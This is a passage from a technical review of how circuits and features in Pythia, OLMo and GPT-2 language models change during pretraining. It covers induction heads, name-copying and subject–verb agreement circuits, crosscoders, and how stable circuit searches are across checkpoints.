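In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads also stopped attending to B, but they started attending to the earlier A, which is another step in finding the right continuation. Ablating one of them at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large effect given that the final models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time on these random sequences. The ablation was necessary because a head can lose its characteristic attention pattern and still contribute to the same function. Xu studied only one training run of each model, so other runs might replace different heads.

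Induction heads form too early to explain why attention's share of the bigram subnetwork grows late in training. Attention sinks fit the timing better. These are heads that give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Xu found that in Pythia 1B, none of the heads were attention sinks at step 512, 11% were at step 3,000, 46% at step 38,000 and 58% at the end of training.

Sinks could affect the subnetwork through the alignment that Chang and Bergen suggest. If these heads copy much the same vector from the first position in every text, this vector could be the constant input that the subnetwork cannot restore without attention parameters. No one has tested this, but if it is right, most of the attention parameters that the subnetwork gains late in training should be in the fifth layer or above, because Pythia 1B never develops sinks in its first four layers.

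## Grammar and name-copying circuits: heads change while the method stays

In Pythia 1B, some induction heads replaced others while the model kept its ability to continue repeated sequences. Tigges and colleagues showed that circuits for whole tasks can change in the same way, in the first large study of task circuits during pretraining. Two studies from October 2026 followed name copying and grammar in much finer detail.

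### Four tasks and an automatic search

Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four simple tasks that researchers had already studied in other models.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct continuation | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (the name task) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 70 |
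| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | 200 |

Each prompt has a corrupted version, such as "The key on the cabinet" for the last task. Corrupting every connection one at a time would take far too long for so many checkpoints. The researchers instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effects of all connections together:

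1. Run the model on the normal and corrupted prompts, and record the output of every attention head and MLP layer.
2. For each connection between two components, estimate how much performance would change if the connection carried the corrupted value. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two values by a gradient, averaged over several points between the corrupted and normal inputs.
3. Rank the connections by the size of their estimated effects.
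4. Keep the top-ranked connections, corrupt all the others, and find the smallest number that meets the 80% performance threshold. The search considers up to 5% of all connections.

All the models except Pythia 70M reached about the same final performance on each task, and beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn sooner. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, which Tigges and colleagues tested without searching for circuits, learned at about the same pace as Pythia 160M.

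The relevant attention heads also appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and learned the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which raise the score of "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which read the correct name and copy it to the end of the prompt, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the model learned the name task. Copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period. In Pythia, they help with this task by lowering the score of the repeated name.

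### Heads that lose their roles

Heads are labeled (layer, head), counting from zero. In Pythia 160M, head (4,6) started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, (5,9), lost this behavior toward the end of training, as (11,0) showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks remained fairly stable.

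To measure name moving, Tigges and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. The head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. They measured successor behavior in a similar way. Both scores also depend on the first MLP layer, so a score can fall because that layer has changed. But such a change would probably affect many heads at once, so a sudden drop in only one head more likely comes from the head itself.

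A head that stops moving names may still contribute to the task in another way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) groups the heads in Pythia 160M's name circuit by role. It lists (4,6) as an induction head, which performs an earlier step of the same method, and (8,2), (8,10), (9,4) and (10,7) as the name movers.

### Testing whether the method persists

To see whether the model still solved the name task in the same way after its heads had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the method used at the end of training. It has three steps:

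1. Induction heads, and in larger models also duplicate-token heads, provide the information that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary", while the copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

They then tested each step with path patching, which measures how much one group of heads affects the model's output through another group. For the second step, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from an altered prompt, held the other heads at their normal outputs, and recorded what the name movers computed. They ran the normal prompt again, replacing only the name movers' outputs with the recorded ones, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" fell. The step's score is this effect divided by the effect of all the heads that could influence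 the name movers.

The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the heads' direct effect on the answer, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%. Once the circuit had formed, all three scores stayed stable in the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even when individual heads changed roles. Because the researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, the scores show that heads of the right kind kept performing most of each step, even if the individual heads changed, which is good evidence for head replacement.

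It is weaker evidence that nothing else about the method changed. A head needed a copying or copy-suppression score of only 10% to count toward the last step, so it could change considerably and still qualify. More importantly for the question of migration, the scores compare attention heads only with each other, so they could have stayed just as high if an MLP layer had gradually taken over part of a step.

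Models can do the name task with different numbers of heads, so it isn't surprising that the heads change. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while another run needed five. The two models had accuracies of 99% and 97%.

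### Fewer neurons and a different head for agreement

Tigges and colleagues thought subject–verb agreement mostly involved MLP layers, so they didn't track the roles of attention heads in this task. Yao and colleagues studied both neurons and heads in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M. To pass the agreement test, a model had to choose the correct verb after both the singular and plural versions of a phrase such as "The key to the cabinet".

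At step 512, every model passed less than 2% of the pairs because they always preferred the singular verb. At step 2,000, the ten Pythia 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia 1B reached 99.0%. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to a median of 91.7% for the 410M runs and 94.8% for Pythia 1B. The models learned the task in less than 2% of training, but their circuits changed a great deal afterwards.

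The table shows these changes in Pythia 1B. The second column gives the number of MLP neurons at the subject's position that together are at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. The other columns give the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency scores at the end of the prompt.

| Step | Neurons at the subject | Head (15,7) | Head (15,2) | Head (13,7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
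| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons had fallen by more than 90% by step 8,000. Yao and colleagues tested groups whose sizes were powers of two and interpolated between them, so the smaller differences later in training may not be meaningful. In the eight Pythia 410M runs without training problems, the number was between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end of training.

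The other two runs had loss spikes during training, and their circuits changed completely. In one, the necessary group had 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 entirely different ones at the end. This run's agreement performance didn't suffer, so the change wouldn't have been visible in the model's outputs.

In Pythia 1B, the neurons also began to work through a different head during training. To trace a neuron near the subject, the researchers repeated the sufficiency test on it while blocking the change from reaching one head. If the effect disappeared, it had passed through that head. Early in training, the most important neurons worked mainly through (15,7). They then began to work through (13,7) as well, and by the end most of them worked through (13,7).

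The old head, (15,7), read the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. By the end of training, the new head, (13,7), also got about half as much information from the preposition as from the subject, so other parts of the model must have copied the number to the preposition first. The model still carries the subject's number to the verb through attention, but now also by way of the preposition.

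The leading head also changed in six of the ten Pythia 410M runs, and none of the ten had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. The replacement was sometimes in an earlier layer and sometimes in a later one, with no consistent direction.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit, partly by hand, from Pythia 1B's final checkpoint. It has ten neurons at the subject, head (13,7), and eight neurons at the end of the prompt. The ten neurons respond to plural nouns and stay almost inactive for singular nouns and other words. The head carries this information to the end of the prompt, where some of the eight neurons raise the correct verb's score and others lower it.

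Replacing this circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb. Doing the same to the head and every neuron in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, removed 83%. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, but it worked much less well when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb.

Fewer neurons perform the function, but they are still in MLP layers and each has a larger effect, so the smaller number doesn't mean that MLP layers became less important. Neurons at the end of the prompt also became more important. The largest estimated effect of any neuron there rose from 0.01 at step 2,000 to 0.69 at the end of training.

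The small circuit leaves out the first MLP layer because removing that layer's information did much broader damage. When the researchers replaced its output at the subject with an average, the loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82 nats. The same change to the sixth MLP layer had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the first MLP layer creates the information about grammatical number that the rest of the circuit carries to the verb. This is possible because a noun's number usually depends only on the token itself.

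Circuits may continue to change long after 300 billion tokens, where Pythia's training stops. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined how consistently the same components matter across examples of a task in OLMo 2 1B, which trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, and most of the later decline came between 76 and 399 billion.

### Copying the wrong name before suppression develops

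Tigges and colleagues tested whether the name circuit was stable only after all its types of head had appeared. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the earlier period, when Pythia models temporarily prefer the wrong name. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the correct name scores higher than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50%.

At step 2,000, Pythia 160M had an accuracy of 31.7%. Nine other training runs of the same size had an average low point of 27.7%, so the low accuracy wasn't specific to one run. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, but it gave the repeated name about twice the probability of the correct one. On almost 99% of the prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

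To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 attention heads that made the preference worse. On a separate set of prompts, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts in which no name occurred twice. This raised the score of the correct name relative to the repeated one by 0.80. A different test showed that the heads were copying names. When the researchers replaced the information the heads read from the first "John" with information from another name, the heads raised that name's score instead.

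These copying heads include (4,6) and (5,9). Step 2,000 is about 4.2 billion tokens into training, almost exactly the point at which Tigges and colleagues found that (4,6) had become a name mover. At that point, (4,6) could copy names but was helping to copy the wrong one. Head (5,9), which later became the model's main successor head, was also among the strongest contributors to the wrong name. A copy score alone therefore can't show that a head helps solve the task.

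The model recovered as other heads learned to suppress the repeated name. In the final Pythia 160M, the most important of these heads is (8,9), which the researchers traced back through training.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to the score of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
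| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether this change was enough to fix the problem by copying the head's final parameters into the model at step 2,000 and leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. The score difference between the two names moved 35% of the way to its final value, compared with 68% in Pythia 410M and 41% in Pythia 1B. Copying eight randomly chosen heads had little effect, ranging from −5% to 11%.

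Multiplying the early head's output by 16 still left accuracy at only 36%, so head (8,9) acquired a new function rather than strengthening one it already had. Other heads were also suppressing the name by the end, since the final model still got 78% of prompts right when the researchers removed the information head (8,9) provided.

The method itself changed from copying names to copying them and suppressing the repeated one. This isn't head replacement, because suppression was almost absent until head (8,9) and similar heads learned it. The change is compatible with the stability that Tigges and colleagues found, because they began measuring after it.

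A simple rule that fits most examples may be enough to cause such a dip. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. In 90% to 98% of the examples, the answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first symbol appeared again at the end, and the answer was the middle one. All ten models scored below chance on these exceptions for a time before learning them. They learned the more common rule first, much as language models learn bigrams before longer patterns. It is unclear whether the same imbalance in ordinary text causes the dip in Pythia.

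### The first MLP layer in the name task

Dahiya and Blondin also examined the first MLP layer. They replaced its output with the output from a matching prompt in which a third name replaces the second "John". At the low point, this swap improved the relative score of the correct name in all five Pythia models they tested, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They describe the layer as an early source of information sensitive to repetition.

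In Pythia, however, this layer can't detect repetition, because its output depends only on the current token. On these prompts, the replacement changes the layer's output only at the second mention, where it provides information about a different name. Later layers then can't use that information to link the two occurrences of "John". The experiment shows that later layers use this layer's information about the name, but not that the layer itself contains a mechanism for the task.

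The suppression head also depends on the first MLP layer. In the final Pythia 160M, the same replacement reduced head (8,9)'s attention to the second "John" from 93% to 68%. Almost none of this effect passed directly from the MLP layer to the head, so layers in between must have carried or transformed the information.

In two GPT-2-style models, the replacement improved the relative score of the correct name by 1.12 and 1.47 at step 1,500. At the end of training, it lowered that score by 4.08 and 4.61, enough that the models again scored the wrong name higher on average. The first MLP layer was therefore still essential after suppression heads had developed, and attention had learned to use its output without taking over its function.

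### Whether any function moved between layer types

None of the three studies measures a shift from MLP layers to attention. Tigges and colleagues found circuits that contain both MLP layers and attention heads, but they report only the total number of components, which varied considerably during training with no clear pattern. Counting MLP layers and heads separately at each checkpoint would have been possible but crude, because a whole MLP layer is one component in these circuits and would count the same if it lost half of its function.

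Yao and colleagues measured neurons and heads separately, but the results don't show a growing role for attention. In Pythia 1B, the scores of the five leading heads add up to 94% at both step 2,000 and the end of training, and to slightly less in between. This comparison is rough because the effects of different heads may not be additive. But there is little reason to expect growth in this task, because only attention can carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to another position. The model therefore needs attention as soon as it can do the task.

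The same is true of the name task, so neither task is a good test of whether bigram prediction moves into attention. Either an MLP layer or an attention layer can make a bigram prediction. Succession is the closest to bigram prediction among the functions that Tigges and colleagues tracked. In a list such as "1 2 3", the current token is enough to suggest the next one, so an MLP layer or a head attending to the current position could make the prediction.

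The heads' successor behavior eventually declined, but performance on the greater-than task didn't. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have performed the task, each with a larger effect. Some of the computation may also have moved from attention into MLP layers. Researchers could test this directly by ablating successor heads and MLP layers, separately and together, on simple lists at early and late checkpoints.

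## Facts in OLMo 7B and learned features in Pythia

Researchers studied the name and agreement tasks by identifying the components that perform them and tracking those components through training. They can also track every attention head and MLP layer, or track what the residual stream represents, regardless of which components produced it. Both alternatives can reveal changes outside a known circuit, but most studies of the residual stream can't show whether a change came from MLP layers or attention.

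### Sorting OLMo 7B's components into roles

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) tracks the 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers of OLMo 7B as the model learns facts. It uses 160 facts from ten relations, with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of". The answer is a person's name in three relations and a place in most of the others. The study covers 40 checkpoints between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at 2.7 trillion.

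OLMo reached 80% accuracy on the location group by about 105 billion tokens, but didn't reach it on names until about 290 billion. The final model answers all 160 facts correctly with a probability above 75%, so the set excludes any facts that it learned and later lost.

To find the components behind each predicted token, Hakimi and colleagues used a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed for large models. It traces a prediction backwards from the final residual stream. At each step the stream is a sum of vectors, such as the previous stream and an MLP layer's output, and the method keeps the vectors that account for enough of the sum. If y is the sum and z is one of the vectors, then

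proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁, 0)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of z is its proximity divided by the total for all the vectors in the sum. For example, if the stream is (3, 1) and an MLP layer adds (1, 2), the sum is (4, 3). The stream's proximity is 4 and the MLP layer's is 3, so the MLP layer has an importance of 3/7, or 43%.

This method is about 100 times faster than a search that corrupts one connection at a time, but it measures how much a component adds to the residual stream, not what the model would lose without it. *The Same But Different* (2024) also notes that the method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

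Hakimi and colleagues then gave each component a role according to the tokens it helps to predict. A head qualifies for a role if it appears in the circuits for more than 10% of the relevant tokens, and it gets the broadest role it qualifies for. The table shows how many heads had each role. The entity counts were worked out from the totals.

| Role | Relevant tokens | Heads early in training | Heads at the end |
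|---|---|---|---|
| General | The whole sentence | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The answer for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Any role | | 113 | 423 |

The share of heads with a role rose from 11% to 41%. General heads mostly kept their role or became relation-answer heads. Fact-answer heads changed the most, often going from no role to fact-answer and back. Heads switched roles often in the early and late layers and less often in layers 10 to 18.

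The MLP layers changed much less. All 32 contributed throughout, most in the general role. Many switched from general to relation-answer at around 150 to 170 billion tokens. There were few other switches, and almost none from the middle layers up.

### Heads and whole MLP layers are unequal units

Attention heads changing roles while MLP layers stay steady isn't evidence that functions moved from MLP layers into attention, because Hakimi and colleagues found no function that the MLP layers lost. A head that gains a fact-answer role may be taking over from another head, as in Pythia, or doing something new.

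The asymmetry may come largely from the method. An MLP layer's output is one of only two vectors in its sum, so it easily counts as important. Attention's output is split by head and by the position each head reads, which at the tenth token makes 320 vectors, plus the residual stream. Ferrando and Voita therefore expect MLP layers to score higher than heads. Hakimi and colleagues compensated by requiring an MLP layer to appear for 90% of the relevant tokens. They warn, however, that this high threshold and the grouping of many neurons into one unit could make MLP layers look more general than they are.

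Larger units also look more stable. In one training run of Pythia 410M, subject–verb agreement moved to an entirely different group of neurons, which might not have shown up in a count of whole MLP layers. Whole attention layers might look as stable as MLP layers, since OLMo has on average three or four active heads per layer even at the start. A fairer comparison would divide each MLP layer into 32 groups of neurons or treat each attention layer as one unit.

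The role definitions can also exaggerate turnover. The answers are only a few tokens long, and a head can become a fact-answer head by appearing in the circuit for a single token. If it appears for two whole answers in the same relation, it usually counts as a relation-answer head instead. Heads close to the importance threshold could therefore gain and lose the fact-answer role almost at random. Of the heads that had this role in either of the last two versions of the model, only about a fifth had it in both, but those versions are 1.9 trillion training tokens apart.

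Comparing the importance scores themselves, summed over all heads in a layer, would be a better test for a shift toward attention, because an MLP layer can keep its role while its importance falls.

This method separates MLP layers from attention, but it gives little information about simple token statistics. It would probably classify a component that promotes "the" after "of" as general, along with components that do many other things. The first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, also comes long after the point when Pythia's outputs most resemble a bigram model's.

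Hakimi and colleagues say they couldn't use the method on Pythia because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel. But the importance formula applies to any sum of vectors, so it should be possible to adapt the method. It could even be more useful on Pythia, because heads and MLP layers would be part of the same sum.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents one property, such as "plural noun". A sparse autoencoder finds features in three steps:

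1. An encoder converts the stream's vector at one token into a long list of feature activations, most of which are zero.
2. A decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the vector.
3. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small, often through a penalty on their activations.

At the token "keys", for example, the vector might be roughly 3 times a "plural noun" direction plus 2 times a direction for "keys" itself.

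If researchers train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they don't know which features correspond. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, start each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint, so a feature keeps its place in the list. Another solution is a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced to compare layers and models. Applied to checkpoints, it produces one shared list of activations f from all of them, and reconstructs each checkpoint t with its own set of directions:

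f = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ + b)

reconstruction of aₜ = Dₜ f + cₜ

Here aₜ is the stream's vector at checkpoint t, Eₜ and Dₜ are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and cₜ are constants, and σ sets low values to zero. A feature counts as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed. The length of its direction in Dₜ indicates its strength at that checkpoint, and a length close to zero means the feature contributes almost nothing.

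### Features that exist before training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B, including all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000. The crosscoders found up to 98,304 features in the residual stream after a middle layer. To check that the length of a feature's decoder vector measures the feature's strength, they trained simple classifiers to detect 6,144 features at each checkpoint. Classifiers made fewer errors on features with longer vectors, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

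Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features existed in the untrained model, suddenly weakened and recovered around step 128, and then gradually declined. Emergent features started to form around step 1,000, and most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

Features in an untrained model are unsurprising, because every occurrence of a token starts from the same random embedding and its vectors stay similar in later layers. Xu and colleagues also found features for single tokens from the start in Pythia 410M, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Using crosscoders for all 12 layers of Pythia 160M, Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers exist from initialization. This fits the idea that early layers mostly process single tokens, but the residual stream after the first layer already combines the embedding with the output of attention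 and the MLP layer.

Based on these patterns, Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. They suggest that Pythia first learns unigram and bigram statistics without forming distinct new features, then forms features that reduce the loss further.

Their evidence for the statistical phase comes from the model's outputs, not its features. The KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true unigram and bigram distributions fell quickly to low values. If the predictions were averaged over many contexts, as the method suggests, a good language model would also match these distributions, even though its individual predictions depend on much more than frequency. The training loss is more informative, because it came close to the lowest value possible for a model that uses only these statistics.

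A crosscoder could easily miss how a model learns bigrams. To predict "the" after "to", a model has to represent the token "to", which it does before training, and then connect this representation to a higher score for "the". This connection requires no new feature, and could appear as a change in an existing feature's direction or only in the unembedding matrix, which the crosscoder doesn't read. Ge and colleagues found that most features change direction around step 1,000, to almost a right angle from their earlier direction. This is close to when Pythia's outputs most resemble bigram predictions, but many kinds of learning could cause the same change, including a rotation of the whole residual stream.

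The weakening around step 128 may also be related to token statistics. Pythia 70M's surprisals are most like word frequencies at that step, so the model gives similar predictions after every token. A large vector shared by all positions could produce these predictions. Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's vectors to the same average length, so a large shared vector would make features for individual tokens look weaker. They describe this effect in a GPT-2-style model, where large position vectors make the initialization features look weak at first.

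### When one concept appears as several features

Features for longer patterns form later. In Pythia 6.9B, features that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although Pythia 1B has induction heads by step 3,000. The difference in model size may explain this gap, but it may also mean that attention heads can provide a general ability long before the residual stream contains all the features that eventually use it.

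Crosscoders can also make a steady function look like a series of replacements. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia 160M that respond to long repeated passages and that replaced one another in turn during training. Larger crosscoders split the same concept into more features, but almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. Ge and colleagues think that the model refines the concept as it trains, and that a larger crosscoder gives each version its own feature.

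A feature that seems to exist at only one checkpoint may also be present at others. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder comparing a base model with its chat version can make a shared feature look exclusive to one of them. The sparsity penalty can shrink the feature's direction to zero in one model even though the information is still there, or other features can reconstruct the same information. The same could happen between checkpoints.

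It therefore helps to test whether a feature affects predictions at each checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much removing each feature would weaken subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, and divided the feature's total effect among the three checkpoints. A feature for the word piece "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at the first checkpoint and 15% at the last, while a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last.

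This and the preposition's role in Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit both suggest that prepositions become important to agreement late in training. But Bayazit and colleagues read only the output of the middle block, so they can't tell whether an MLP layer or an attention head wrote the preposition feature. The "-ans" feature's decline applies only to agreement, so it doesn't show that the model stopped using single tokens to predict the next token.

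### Persistent features in Pythia 160M and 410M

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders for seven checkpoints and four layers of each model. They recorded the features' activations at 20,000 token positions, paired the features of neighboring checkpoints one to one to maximize the total correlation, and rejected pairs with a correlation below 0.5. A feature counted as persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

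By this definition, Pythia 160M had 51 persistent features, 37 of which already existed at step 1,000. Pythia 410M had 49, of which 29 existed by then. To see whether the persistent features mattered, the researchers removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured the increase in loss compared with a model that runs on the autoencoders' reconstructions.

They also removed two comparison groups of about the same size, one of top-level features that didn't persist and the other of bottom-level features. Features form a rough hierarchy, in which a top-level feature is active on most of the tokens that activate certain narrower ones. The table gives the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

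| Features removed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Top-level, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom-level | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features did the most damage in both models. The evidence that persistence itself matters is much stronger in Pythia 410M, because in Pythia 160M the interval for persistent features overlaps with the interval for the other top-level features. Even in Pythia 410M, removing bottom-level features did more damage than removing top-level features that hadn't persisted, which makes the hierarchy a less convincing explanation.

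It is also unclear what the important features do. In Pythia 160M, Stecher and colleagues had a language model label each persistent feature based on the eight tokens that activated it most strongly. Removing the 32 features with clear labels, such as sentence openings or word endings, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats. Those 19 respond most strongly to tokens such as broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and HTML separators, which are probably too rare in the Pile to explain such a large increase. Persistent features tend to be active on many different tokens, so the eight strongest examples may be a poor guide to what they usually contribute.

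The study therefore shows that some broad features form early and remain important, but it does not show that they carry bigram statistics. It analyzes no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, when Pythia's outputs go through the unigram phase and most of the bigram phase.

The persistent features were already active on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions changed a great deal. Giving the features of the final Pythia 160M their directions from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than removing the features entirely. Their function may still have stayed the same, because if later layers adapted as the directions rotated, the old directions would no longer work in the final model.

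A feature can also disappear because the autoencoder stops working well. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The residual stream had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the autoencoder couldn't describe it with sparse features. By the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction damaged predictions more than replacing it with an average.

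### Features in each layer's own output

All of these feature studies examine the residual stream, where the outputs of attention and MLP layers are already added together. If attention took over a feature from an MLP layer and wrote it in the same direction, the stream would look the same.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a crosscoder that avoids part of this problem. Its encoder reads the stream before an MLP layer, and its decoder reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream, only in the output, and in both. Training such a crosscoder on several Pythia checkpoints could show whether the first MLP layer gradually stops writing certain token features.

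Attention is harder to analyze in this way because its output also depends on earlier positions, which the encoder doesn't read. For bigram predictions, researchers could avoid this by running the model on one token at a time, as Im and colleagues did. A crosscoder could then reconstruct attention's output separately from the MLP layer's output at each checkpoint. It would have to be small because there would be only one input per vocabulary token. If a feature for "to" became weaker in the MLP output and stronger in the attention output, this would suggest a transfer. Ablating each output would show whether the prediction of "the" had moved with the feature.

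## What a series of checkpoints can and cannot show

Even a crosscoder that separated attention's output from the MLP layers' output would only show that a measurement came out differently at two checkpoints. To conclude that training moved a mechanism, and to say why, researchers also need evidence that:

1. the difference is larger than the difference between repeated measurements of one checkpoint
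2. the model computes its predictions differently, and the search hasn't just found another equally good set of components
3. other training runs show the same change, and the saved checkpoints are sound
4. one component gained the function as another lost it
5. something specific in training caused the change.

Little of this evidence exists yet for attention's growing share of the bigram subnetwork, but studies of other circuits show that each condition can easily fail.

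### Repeated searches at one checkpoint

Makou and colleagues measured how much the results of a circuit search vary when the model and the task stay the same. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands and one mixed set, and ran three searches for each of these five conditions, with newly drawn words each time. The table shows the average overlap between two circuits, as a share of their combined connections.

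| Model | Same frequency band | Different frequency bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia 1B, the circuits found by two searches under the same conditions shared less than half of their combined connections. An overlap of 0.47 between a circuit found early in training and one found late would therefore not show that training had replaced much of the circuit, because two searches at a single checkpoint could differ just as much. The circuits from different searches still worked about equally well. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on the words from another search in the same band, it kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its usual accuracy.

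The same problem can affect attention's share of a subnetwork. Suppose one search at an early checkpoint finds that attention holds 12% of the bigram subnetwork's parameters, and one search at a late checkpoint finds 18%. The table shows two invented cases, each with three more searches at each checkpoint.

| Case | Early searches | Late searches | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search is stable | 12%, 11%, 13%, 12% | 18%, 17%, 19%, 18% | 12% → 18% |
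| Search is unstable | 12%, 19%, 10%, 17% | 18%, 11%, 20%, 13% | 14.5% → 15.5% |

In the stable case, every late search gives a higher share than every early one. In the unstable case, the early and late averages differ by only one point, while searches at the same checkpoint differ by up to nine, so the original six-point rise was mostly due to chance.

Chang and Bergen report one subnetwork for each checkpoint and value of λ. They found that other search settings led to a similar loss, but subnetworks with similar loss can still be in different parts of the model. Random variation in individual parameters would typically change the attention share by only about 0.03 percentage points, if each of the 1.38 million parameters in the final Pythia 1B subnetwork independently had a 17.9% chance of being in attention. The greater risk is that a search finds a different way of making the predictions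 and so selects many different parameters together.

Some evidence suggests that repeated searches would not vary widely. Each checkpoint is searched separately, so an unstable search would make the share jump up and down between checkpoints, but Chang and Bergen found late growth in all three models they tracked. Repeating the search five times at one early and one late checkpoint, ten searches in total, would settle whether the variation is large.

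### Many circuits for one task

Search results can differ much more when researchers deliberately look for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the correct name every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random selections of the same sizes would share.

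The two circuits were also spread differently across the layers, especially in the middle of the model. If separate searches had found the first circuit at an early checkpoint and the second at a late one, the mechanism for the task would have seemed to move between layers.

Searches without the penalty also find alternative circuits. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits had 987 connections on average and almost perfect accuracy, but only 20 connections occurred in every circuit.

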